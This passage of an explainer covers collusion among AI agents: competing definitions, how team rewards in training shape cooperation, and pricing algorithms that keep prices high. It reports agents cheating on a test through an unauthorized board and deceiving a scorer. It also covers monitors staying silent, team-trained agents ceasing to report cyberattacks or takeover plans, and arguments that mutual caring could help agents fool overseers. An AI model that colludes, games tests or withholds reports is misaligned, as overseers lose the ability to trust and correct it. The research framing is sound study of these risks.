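# Collusion among AI agents that were trained to cooperate

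## What is collusion between AI agents?

Collusion between AI agents is, roughly, cooperation among them that the people in charge did not want. The standard example is a pair of pricing programs that keep prices high, and much of the early research dealt with such programs. A very different case came to light in the summer of 2026. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company ran in separate compartments used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test. Researchers define collusion in several incompatible ways, and at least one common definition excludes most of what happened on that message board.

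### Agents, rewards and teams

An AI agent is a language model given a task, tools (such as a code editor, a browser or a command line) and permission to take many steps by itself. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question, an agent given a bug report may open the files, change the code, run the tests and try again for hours.

A trained model is cheap to copy, so its developer can run thousands or even millions of copies at once. Each running copy is a separate agent with its own instructions and its own record of what it has done so far. Two such agents may have no information about each other, but they share the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so both have whatever inclinations the training produced. Because the agents around it are often copies of itself, an agent may not need to search for like-minded partners as a human conspirator would.

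Those inclinations come in large part from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a program or another model grades the attempt. The grade is called the reward. For a programming task, it might be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters so that the kinds of steps that led to high rewards become more likely. The reward affects the model only through these adjustments. Researchers use the word policy for the resulting rule, which determines the agent's next action from everything it has seen so far.

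When a task is too big for one agent, developers use an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task among other agents, called subagents, which do the parts and send back results. To translate a large program into another programming language, for example, an orchestrator might give each subagent a few files and work out how the translated files fit together. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and testing, but in some fraction of cases it lets a model delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. Agents can therefore be expected to cooperate in one setting and forbidden to in another.

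Three cases help in comparing the definitions. In the first, a team of agents shares a coding task, and its members message each other freely, as their developer intended. In the second, two agents set prices for rival shops and keep those prices high by responding to each other's price changes. In the third, a monitor, which is an AI system that reads other agents' work to catch misbehavior, sees an agent tampering with its tests and reports the agent to a human. Most people would call only the pricing agents' conduct collusion, though they would probably also call it collusion if the monitor kept quiet as a favor to the other agent.

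### Cooperation that somebody did not want

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It distinguishes collusion, where the cooperation itself is the failure, from two failures that can occur when people want agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents get in each other's way even though their goals are identical. In conflict, agents with partly different goals fight or exhaust a shared resource.

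This definition gives the expected answers. The coding team isn't colluding, because the developer wanted it to cooperate. The sellers are colluding, because markets depend on sellers competing. The monitor's silence also counts as collusion, because the human wanted its report.

Hammond and colleagues knowingly use "collusion" more broadly than its ordinary meaning, which they give as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. They do so because intent is hard to ascribe to a simple trading program, and because existing law may not cover what AI systems do. Economists also separate explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they only observe and respond to each other's moves. That distinction is harder to draw when agents exchange information in forms unlike human speech. Another reason for the broader usage concerns agents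 that learned to work in teams. In a classic cartel, each firm could gain by cheating the others, so the firms must overcome their rivalry before they can collude. Agents with the same goal don't have this rivalry, so they can cooperate smoothly on something no human wants. Hammond and colleagues call such agents jointly misaligned.

Defining collusion as "unwanted" cooperation leaves open who must object to it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the "boundary problem", telling beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion, among the field's open difficulties. A blunter view is that collusion is just cooperation that somebody dislikes, and that nothing in the structure of the behavior distinguishes it from other cooperation. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) lends this view some support. It mainly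 proves that one class of learning algorithms cannot sustain high prices in a standard model of two competing sellers, but its conclusion also notes that the spontaneous cooperation that harms consumers in pricing would be highly desirable in network routing or autonomous navigation.

If collusion is just cooperation that somebody dislikes, as the blunt view holds, then it seems no training method can remove collusion and keep teamwork intact unless it also teaches the agents whose wishes count. The word is still useful, since trespass also depends on what a landowner wants, and people understand it easily once a fence marks the boundary. But the view has to specify who "somebody" is. Whoever stood to profit from the tampered tests surely dislikes the cooperation between the monitor and the human, but that cooperation isn't collusion.

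### Gain for some at the expense of others

A definition from 2023 rests on gains and losses instead of anyone's wishes. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from a partially observable stochastic game: several agents act step by step in a shared environment, each sees only part of it, and each collects a reward at every step. A joint policy π lists the policies of all the agents. The expected return of agent k under π is

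U<sub>k</sub>(π) = E[ r<sub>k,0</sub> + γ r<sub>k,1</sub> + γ² r<sub>k,2</sub> + … ],

where r<sub>k,t</sub> is the agent's reward at step t, E is the average over everything left to chance, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Now take a baseline policy π and an alternative π′, a set C of at least two colluders, and a set V of at least one victim, with no agent in both sets. The alternative π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if and only if

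U<sub>j</sub>(π′) > U<sub>j</sub>(π) for every colluder j in C, and U<sub>i</sub>(π′) < U<sub>i</sub>(π) for every victim i in V.

In words, every colluder does better under the alternative than under the baseline, and every victim does worse. The alternative is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning no agent could raise its own return by changing only its own policy. Foxabbott and colleagues leave out secrecy because the harm is the same without it, and they leave out intention because they do not want to assume that artificial systems have any.

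The sellers show how this works. Suppose a unit costs each shop 4 euros, prices come in whole euros, and 100 customers, who would pay up to 10, each buy one unit a day from the cheaper shop and split evenly when prices match. Competition brings the price down to 5, and each shop earns 50 euros a day. If both charge 8, each earns 200 and every customer pays 3 euros more, so the high price is weakly collusive. Is it also an equilibrium? A shop that drops to 7 takes all the customers and earns 300 for one day. If its rival then charges 5 forever after, both shops earn 50 a day from then on. Staying at 8 is at least as good when

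200/(1 − γ) ≥ 300 + 50γ/(1 − γ),

which holds whenever γ is 0.4 or more. Sellers that give the future that much weight can hold the high price without exchanging a word. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) builds the threat into its own definition: agents collude when punishment for deserters keeps their earnings above the competitive equilibrium and a third party ends up worse off than it would be there.

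The coding team does not collude, because it has no victim. But if its good teamwork wins a contract that a rival team would otherwise have won, its members gain and the rival loses, so ordinary competence meets the conditions for weak collusion. A football team that passes the ball also meets them when the baseline is a team that never passes. Someone therefore has to choose a sensible baseline, and that choice makes the definition depend on human wishes again.

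The monitor poses a worse problem for the definition. If the human counts as a player and the monitor earns reward for correct reports, then a report that benefits them both and leaves the caught agent worse off counts as collusion against that agent. If the human doesn't count as a player, a monitor that keeps quiet harms no player, so its silence isn't collusion. The definition also requires every colluder to gain, which leaves a gap that matters for agents trained to cooperate. It excludes a monitor that gives up its own reward to protect another agent, and an agent that sacrifices itself for a group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent was asked to accept "permadeath" while a peer argued that its sacrifice could "save hundreds".

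The definition is easy to apply when rewards are explicit. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) applied it to a four-player bluffing game in which only the next player may challenge a claim. When two players had a private channel, their rate of challenging fell from 0.976 to 0.307 because they let each other's bluffs pass. Their rewards rose, in one comparison from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game, while the other two players' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06. Zeng and Rudzicz tested only for weak collusion because language models do not necessarily play equilibrium strategies.

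Outside games, nobody specifies the agents' payoffs. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that language models may have no coherent utilities to compare, and that the 2026 incident left no agent worse off. The incident harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no agent involved. They add that assuming definite utilities brings intention back into the definition. That last point looks too strong, because Zeng and Rudzicz used the game's score and assumed nothing about what the agents wanted. The point about Hugging Face is better, because adding the company as a player would require someone to invent a reward function for it.

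Rose and colleagues therefore define collusion by what agents do. Two or more agents collude if they have communicated, whether directly, through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions, and this communication leads them to take harmful actions. Ideally the definition would also require that an agent would not have acted this way without the communication, but checking that means rerunning events with a message removed, which is often impossible. Under this definition, the sellers collude, since each watches the other's prices, but the coding team and the reporting monitor do not. These answers are right, but they depend on an outside party, such as the platform's operator, to decide which actions are harmful, which is very close to relying on "unwanted" again.

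People who build tests for collusion often use even narrower definitions. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) say that agents in a team collude when they form a coalition that pursues secondary goals and degrades the joint objective. They measure this by regret, the shortfall from the best cooperative result. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* treats collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because it interacts with other agents. This definition fits the monitor very well, even when the monitor loses by staying silent, but it fits the sellers badly, because a pricing agent told to maximize profit may be keeping to its role exactly.

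### A secret agreement

Dictionaries define collusion more simply, as a secret agreement. By this definition, the coding team does not collude, because it would tell any outsider what it was doing, but it would start to collude if its members set up a hidden channel. A monitor colludes if it has privately agreed to overlook what it should report, but not if it reports openly. However, the definition excludes the sellers, because they post their prices in public and have agreed on nothing.

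Secrecy has some merit as a criterion for collusion. Researchers can judge it from the agents' conduct, without settling whose interests matter. Secret collusion is also the kind to fear most while humans can still switch agents off, because humans can stop a plot they can see. Not all specialist definitions include secrecy, though. Idowu and colleagues say collusion usually means a coordinated deviation from rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense, and their definition doesn't mention hiding.

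Under the secrecy definition, agents that openly cooperate against the rules do not collude, however much damage they do. Much of the 2026 incident fits that description. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, saw little sign that the agents were trying to escape human notice. But according to Axios, only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Anyone using the secrecy definition has to decide whether failing to report counts as secrecy or only active hiding does. They also have to decide whom the secret must be kept from, since the agents worked to deceive the automated scorer. A developer that screened only for coded messages and concealment could find nothing wrong with agents that planned a break-in on a board anyone could read.

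### What agents can do together and what they will do

Under any of these definitions, it helps to distinguish agents' capability to collude from their propensity to do so. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a description of research that the foundation would like to fund, calls for measures of both. Some agents might repeatedly try to collude and fail, while others might be able to collude flawlessly but never try. Capability and propensity also require different precautions. For example, closing a communication channel limits what agents can do but doesn't change what they are inclined to do.

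Most studies have tested whether agents can collude, but Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether they choose to. They offered agents two optional tools, a private channel to one partner and a private strategic hint, and told them that the tools were secret and unfair to the other players. Declining carried no penalty. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools in neutral words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. A refusal rate measured under one wording therefore does not reliably predict the rate under another.

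A model's propensity to collude also depends on which other models are in the group. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the hint, but only 3% of the offers ended in an alliance, because it nearly always picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and Claude declined. The models made these choices in a bluffing card game, where having a secret partner can seem like part of the game, so the results are weak evidence about what the models would do with access to a company's servers. Evidence closer to deployment is scarce. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent testing in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a model: some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated business competition named Vending Bench Arena.

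### A working definition

From here on, collusion means agents cooperating in a way that the people responsible for them did not want and that works against those people or a third party. Like Hammond and colleagues' definition, this one depends on human judgment, but it specifies that the judgment belongs to the people responsible for the agents. Like Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, it requires a victim, but the victim can be a person or company outside the game, and not every colluder has to gain. Collusion doesn't have to be secret, so agents that openly break the rules together are colluding. It doesn't require messages either, so tacit collusion counts.

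The coding team does not collude, and neither does the monitor that reports. A monitor that keeps quiet for another agent's sake does collude, even if its silence leaves it worse off. Whether the selling agents collude depends on what the shop owners wanted. If the owners told their agents to fix prices, the owners are running a cartel and using the agents to carry it out. If the owners wanted honest competition and the agents settled on high prices anyway, the agents colluded. The definition does not settle the case where the owners asked only for profit and never looked at how the agents made it.

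## How does training reward agents for working together?

Whether training teaches an agent to help other agents depends mostly on whose results count toward its reward. A developer can score each agent on its own work, its team's work, or a mixture, and can also train only some of the agents.

### Scoring each agent alone

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for solving its own task and 0 for failing. Helping another agent adds nothing to that reward, and it takes time the agent could have spent on its own task. If helping sometimes makes the agent fail, training will make it help less often.

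Helping can cost more when the reward depends on a comparison. Most of the language-model systems described below use some form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the training software compares each attempt with the group's average. An attempt with reward R<sub>i</sub> gets the advantage

A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − μ)/σ,

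where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around that average. If the advantage is positive, the software makes the steps in that attempt more likely. If it is negative, the software makes them less likely.

If one attempt in a group of five succeeds, μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.4, so the successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2. If that agent helped one other agent succeed by passing on its solution, μ would rise to 0.4 and σ to about 0.49, and the helper's advantage would fall to about 1.2. If it helped all four succeed, every attempt's reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the group. An agent that is going to fail anyway also does worse by helping, since a second success elsewhere in the group lowers its advantage from −0.5 to about −0.8.

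Developers normally run the attempts in a group separately, so this rivalry has little effect on how the agents behave. If agents did find a way to exchange answers during such training, the formula would favor those that didn't share theirs.

### Sharing reward within a team

OpenAI used a simple formula for sharing reward when it trained agents to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. Some events, such as a hero's death, changed only that hero's points, while others, such as winning the game, counted for the whole team. OpenAI then blended each hero's points with its teammates', using a number between 0 and 1 that *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls team spirit, or τ. If hero i earns ρ<sub>i</sub> and the average over all five heroes, including i, is ρ̄, then the hero's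 final reward is

r<sub>i</sub> = (1 − τ)ρ<sub>i</sub> + τρ̄.

Each hero keeps what it earned when τ = 0, while all five receive the same reward when τ = 1, no matter which of them earned the points.

An example shows how much τ matters. Five agents each have a 20% chance of solving their own task, so on average the team gets 1.0 successes. One agent could give up its task and scout for the rest, trying out approaches and telling the others what works. Suppose that this raises the other four agents' chances to 40% each. The team now averages 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 successes, though the scout has none of its own. The scout's expected reward is

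- (1 − τ) × 0.2 + τ × 0.2 = 0.2 if it works on its own task, and
- (1 − τ) × 0 + τ × 1.6/5 = 0.32τ if it scouts.

Scouting increases the scout's reward when 0.32τ is greater than 0.2, that is, when τ is above 0.625. Below that value, training discourages scouting even though scouting would raise the team's total by 60%.

The same reasoning applies to any sacrifice. In a team of n agents, training rewards a sacrifice if the others' combined gain is more than 1 + n(1 − τ)/τ times the agent's own loss. For five agents, the gain must be more than about 12.7 times the loss at τ = 0.3 and 2.25 times at τ = 0.8. At τ = 1, training rewards any sacrifice that raises the team's total.

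Team reward encourages agents to give up their own results mainly when the tasks are too hard for them to solve alone. If each agent could solve its task 90% of the time, a scout would give up 0.9 expected successes, and the other four could gain at most 0.4 between them, so no value of τ would make scouting worthwhile.

OpenAI ultimately wanted τ = 1, because it cared about the whole team's success. But full sharing makes it hard for an untrained agent to learn which of its actions were good. In the example, an agent's own success adds only 0.2 to its reward at τ = 1, while its teammates' luck can add up to 0.8. OpenAI therefore started its main training run at τ = 0.3 and raised it to 1.0. The agents from that run beat the world champions in April 2019. A later run also started at 0.3 but ended at 0.8. Both final values are above the point where the example's scout starts to gain.

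OpenAI also trained the heroes to compete with the other team. It subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's own, so anything that raised the opponents' reward lowered the hero's. In most training games, the same network played both sides. Its copies learned to cooperate with the copies that shared their reward and fight the others, which shows that running on the same parameters doesn't by itself make agents allies.

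### When training favors caring about other agents

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has considered when training would produce agents that care about one another's rewards. Such an agent would accept less approval from its overseer so that another instance of the same model could get more. He thinks this willingness greatly affects the risk of an AI takeover, because agents that had it might also help one another fool their overseers or undermine safety tests.

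Shlegeris argues that if instances never interact during training, training selects against caring about the others' rewards. This selection may be quite weak, because an isolated agent has nobody to help and training can act only on the effort it wastes trying. A willingness to help that never affected the agent's behavior could survive training unchanged.

Agents that work side by side will often have chances to help one another, and their developer will usually want them to take those chances. Shlegeris describes several ways to encourage this. For example, the developer could set up an internal market in which agents pay for help, and deduct what they spend from their reward. Such a market favors agents that deal honestly, but not agents that care about each other.

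A cruder method is to give each agent a small share of the other's reward, say 3%, whenever two agents interact. Shlegeris considers this very easy to build and very dangerous. A 3% share gives an agent little reason to sacrifice its own reward, since the other agent would have to gain more than 33 times what the helper lost. But if the helper loses nothing, any share above zero rewards the favor. A monitor that overlooks another agent's cheating may be doing this kind of favor.

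Alternatively, an overseer could judge how much good an agent did by helping others and reward it for that. This gives the overseer some control over which help is rewarded. Shlegeris still expects this to produce agents much more cooperative than the employees of a large company. If he is right, agents could learn to collude because they were rewarded for helping each other, even without deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals.

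The argument is plausible, but it depends on what the training teaches. A developer wants agents that help when their job calls for it. An agent could do this by following an orchestrator's instructions, without giving any weight to another agent's reward. In training, it would look the same as an agent that did give weight to other agents' rewards, as long as the instructions and the team's interests agreed. The two would behave differently in a setting with no orchestrator, where an agent that merely follows instructions would have no particular reason to help anyone.

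### Why developers want agents that cooperate

Shlegeris was unsure how valuable cooperation among AI instances would be. People in a company benefit from knowing different things, but copies of one model mostly know the same things. Recent results partly support his doubt. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents that all ran on one model. When they let a single agent write as much text as a whole team, it achieved about four fifths of the team's improvement in scores. But they estimate that the teams reached similar scores about three times sooner.

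Speed matters more as tasks get longer. An agent working alone takes one step at a time, and its record of the task fills up with material from finished parts. Splitting the work lets several agents proceed at once, each with only the material it needs. The company Moonshot reported in *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) that its orchestrator and subagents finished broad web searches up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, while their accuracy score rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. Zarov and colleagues cite a much larger case, in which OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

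Developers can't get these benefits just by putting a model into a team. Zarov and colleagues tested two other models that lacked their team training in the same setup, and each did worse as a team than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The model they trained did better as a team on 12 of the 16. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in one model on a test of difficult web research. Before training, the model answered 59.0% of the questions alone and 58.0% with subagents. Afterward it answered 66.5% alone and 73.5% with subagents.

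Public evidence that companies train agents to work together is recent and patchy. Researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group published a method for training an orchestrator and its subagents in November 2025, and Moonshot described its own method in February 2026. That May, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identified Moonshot's as the only public industrial case in its collection to explicitly disclose training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. OpenAI has since confirmed that it also does multi-agent training. In November, *Avalon-M1*, from the company General Reasoning, gave an unusually full account of its rewards.

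### Dividing credit between orchestrator and subagents

When an orchestrator sends out five subagents and then gives the right answer, one subagent may have found the crucial fact while another reported nonsense that the orchestrator ignored. The credit assignment problem is how to decide which subagents' actions training should reinforce, and published methods handle it very differently.

Moonshot's method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), avoids the problem by training only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats their reports as information from the outside world. The orchestrator's reward is

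r = λ<sub>1</sub>r<sub>parallel</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>r<sub>finish</sub> + r<sub>perf</sub>,

where r<sub>perf</sub> measures the quality of the final result, r<sub>parallel</sub> rewards creating subagents, and r<sub>finish</sub> rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot added r<sub>parallel</sub> because the orchestrator tended to fall back on doing everything itself. That term invited reward hacking, since an orchestrator could collect it by launching subagents with no sensible work to do, and r<sub>finish</sub> was meant to prevent this. Moonshot shrank both weights, λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>, to zero over the course of training, so that only the final result counted in the end. As *Kimi K2.5* describes it, PARL rewards an agent for using other agents well. It gives the subagents no reward for helping anyone.

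Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WideSeek-R1*, took the opposite approach. Their orchestrator and subagents share one model, and all of them learn. The training software scores the team's final answer, compares it with other teams' answers to the same question, and gives every agent in the team the same advantage. This is full team reward, like τ = 1. Xu and colleagues chose this simple method partly because they feared that dividing credit more elaborately would invite reward hacking. They also averaged the updates over the agents in each team, which removes an incentive to launch subagents that don't improve the answer. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly uses one model for a planner and its workers, which share responsibility for the final answer.

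Ant Group's method, M-GRPO, rewards subagents for both their team's success and their own work. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses separate models for the orchestrator and the subagents. The orchestrator's reward depends on the format and correctness of its final answer. A subagent's reward is the sum of a format score, the orchestrator's correctness score, and another model's judgment of how well the subagent did its own part. A report in an invalid format earns zero. The software then compares each subagent's reward with the average for all subagents working on the same question, including those on its own team. So a subagent gains both when its team gets the right answer and when it is judged better than its teammates.

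Wu and colleagues tested how much the division of credit matters by training the same starting model in three ways. In one version only the orchestrator learned, and in another all agents shared the team's credit equally. In their own version, called LEAD-RL, a separate model read each subagent's report and judged whether it was helpful, neutral or misleading. A subagent with a misleading report got no positive credit when its team succeeded, and one with a helpful report got no blame when its team failed.

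| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Misleading reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% |
| Orchestrator only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% |
| Equal team credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% |
| Credit adjusted for each report | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% |

With equal credit, the share of helpful reports fell noticeably, as expected if subagents were getting credit for successes they had contributed little to. The rise in misleading reports was small and could be noise. The same judging model also graded the reports during LEAD-RL's training, which may bias the report figures in that version's favor but doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

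*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) also found that rewarding individual contributions helps. Training on the team's outcome alone improved the combined score of all three models tested. A method that also rewarded individual statements, requests and choices beat outcome-only training by more than 20 points on each model. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to reward useful contributions separately, apart from any concern about collusion.

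Giving every agent equal credit can still work. In *Avalon-M1*, an agent in the role of CEO hires up to eight specialists, who talk on a message board and share files. The team's reward is the sum of what its agents earn before a deadline. Every agent on the team gets the same advantage, which is computed by comparing the team's reward with those of other teams on the same task. The comparison group contains 16 teams in most of the training environments, so an agent that helps a teammate raises the group's average by only a sixteenth as much as it raises its own team's reward. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, even though Zarov and colleagues did not try to estimate what each agent had contributed.

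These methods differ in whether they teach agents to sacrifice their own results for the team. A subagent in *WideSeek-R1* submits no answer of its own, so it never has to choose between its own score and another agent's. It learns to contribute to the team's answer because that is its only source of reward. In the Dota 2 game, a hero could lose points so that its team gained more. The teams in *Avalon-M1* can face similar choices, because the environment can reward different agents for different actions before the software adds up the rewards. Training like that in Dota 2 and *Avalon-M1* seems more likely to produce an agent that gives up its own result for others, though nobody has compared the two kinds of training directly.

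### What team-trained agents do when no reward is shared

If training on shared reward creates a lasting disposition to cooperate, agents should cooperate even when they have nothing to gain from one another's success. Baker (2020) tested this in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, using small neural networks that played simple games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Baker's version, each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the other player lost 2.

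Baker trained agents that shared random amounts of reward and had only a noisy estimate of how much they were sharing, then tested them over ten rounds with no sharing. Agents from ordinary selfish training always defected against each other. The agents trained with shared reward learned to cooperate with each other, and they defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. In a three-player version, they also tended to defect against a player they had only seen defect against someone else.

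Baker's experiments show that sharing reward in training can change agents' behavior after the sharing stops, but they don't show blind loyalty to other agents. The agents could see that they were sharing no reward, and their training had included episodes without sharing. Cooperating with a partner that cooperated back also earned them more reward than mutual defection. Their behavior looks like a sensible strategy for dealing with strangers. This reciprocity never emerged when Baker trained agents with equal sharing and told them exactly how much they shared, which is close to ordinary team reward.

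The closest experiment with language models is in *Avalon-M1*. While the teams were training, Zarov and colleagues measured how often a specialist's reasoning included a plan or an offer to help a teammate. This rose from about 10% of team attempts at the start to nearly 60% toward the end. They then tested versions of the model from ten points in training, from step 50 to step 200, in scenarios it had not trained on.

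Generosity did not rise steadily as helpfulness increased. In a public goods game, where players decide how much of their money to put into a common pool, contributions rose from 49% of the money at step 50 to 81% at step 100, then fell to 31% at step 150 and ended at about half. When players could punish those who gave little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. In a stag hunt, each of eight agents could take a safe reward or try for a larger one that required six of them to cooperate. The share that tried for the larger reward fell from 98% to 56%. The later versions didn't talk more about self-interest, but they expressed more concern that the others wouldn't join in.

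Another scenario tested whether agents would sacrifice themselves. Eight crew members were running out of air, and six could survive if two left to die. Enough agents left in every run with the versions tested from training step 50 through step 190. At step 200, the crew failed to agree in 2 of 30 runs, and the air ran out. The willingness to die for the group therefore did not grow steadily with team training. It may have come from team reward in the first 50 steps, or the model may have had it before training.

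Other scenarios gave agents the chance to report wrongdoing to humans. The agents almost always refused to do harm themselves, but in two of three scenarios they became much less likely to tell anyone outside the group as training went on. When other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, an agent alerted the evaluators in 77% of runs at step 50 and in none from step 186 on. In a scenario about taking control from a human committee, agents reported to an independent inspector in every run at step 50 but in at most 7% of runs from step 100 on. In the third scenario, reports of a doctored safety document fell and then largely recovered.

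Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but note that their experiments don't isolate the cause. Long training on individual reward might have had the same effect. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of one language model on the same tasks, one on individual reward and one on team reward, and then test both where no reward is shared. Nobody appears to have published that experiment.

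## How do agents come to coordinate without being trained to?

Agents can come to act together without learning to do so from shared reward. Sellers may keep prices high because each of them profits, copies of one model may make the same choice because they are copies, and a trick may spread because agents can read each other's work. These are cases of incidental coordination, in which the agents' choices align although no training rewarded their joint success. Anyone who attributes an incident to cooperative training has to rule out these other causes first.

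### Self-interest in a repeated market

The two shops described earlier could hold a price of 8 euros without communicating, as long as each gave enough weight to future profits. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether a program would find such a strategy by itself.

Their programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. In the main experiment, two programs each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the pair of prices from the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. After charging price a in situation s, a program updated the matching entry:

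new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + γ × max Q(s′, a′)],

where π is the profit it had just earned, s′ is the situation that followed, max Q(s′, a′) is the table's value for the best price in that situation, γ is the discount factor, and α sets the speed of learning. At first the programs picked prices at random, and they did so less and less often as time went on.

The term with γ lets a program learn that price cuts can reduce its later profit. A cut raises π immediately, but if the rival responds to low prices with low prices, the cut leads to a situation where even the best price earns little, and the table entry for cutting falls. The program learns this from its own profit alone, without being told about retaliation.

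Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (π̄ − π<sup>N</sup>)/(π<sup>M</sup> − π<sup>N</sup>),

where π̄ is the average profit per firm, π<sup>N</sup> the profit under competition and π<sup>M</sup> the profit if the firms priced as a single monopolist. For the two shops, these benchmarks are 50 and 300 euros a day, so a price of 8 euros is a profit gain of 60%. The programs reached 70% to 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how long they experimented. With three sellers instead of two, the gain in the main setup fell from 85% to 64%, and with four it was still 56%.

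To see what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let it choose freely again. The other program cut its price too. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54. Competition in this market gives a price of about 1.47, and monopoly about 1.92. In most cases, both programs returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average.

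### Are the high prices just poor learning?

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program that never discovers that undercutting is profitable will also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked each program's final strategy against the best possible reply to its rival. In about half the sessions, both programs were playing a best reply, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of the profit they could have earned. High prices also mostly disappeared when collusion could not be profitable. With a discount factor of 0.35, so that future punishment hardly mattered, the profit gain was 16%, and most of that could have come from the coarse grid of prices.

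Later work strengthens the objection. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers that experiment too little can lock in high prices because they never learn what undercutting would earn. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites one study in which Q-learning programs with enough experimentation did not collude, and another in which collusion broke down once the programs left their training environment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that sellers can also drift into high prices without any reward or punishment, by repeatedly fitting a faulty model of demand and charging the price calculated from it.

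Other learning programs usually end up competing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard programs with each other and with themselves in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings reached the competitive region. Q-learning is also very slow. With settings in the middle of the range Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, or about 97 years for a shop that changes its price every hour.

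The 2020 experiment is weak evidence that ordinary pricing software will form cartels, but much better evidence that self-interested programs can learn to punish rivals for undercutting. A program that had just failed to discover undercutting would have no obvious reason to retaliate when a rival undercut its price.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that near-monopoly prices can arise even when neither seller threatens to punish the other and each pursues its own revenue. The first seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run does about as well as the best single price would have done. The second seller then picks any pricing rule that earns decent revenue against that algorithm, even one that ignores the first seller's prices.

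Suppose the second shop flips a coin each day to decide whether to charge 7 or 10 euros. The first shop learns that 9 euros is its best price. At 9 it gets all 100 customers on half the days and averages 250 euros a day, whereas at 6 it would get them every day but earn only 200. The second shop sells at 7 on the other days and averages 150. Both earn far more than the 50 euros they would get under competition, and customers pay 8 euros on average instead of 5. Because the second shop sets its prices by coin flip, it can't be threatening to retaliate, so banning programs from retaliating would not necessarily bring prices down.

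### Language models as sellers

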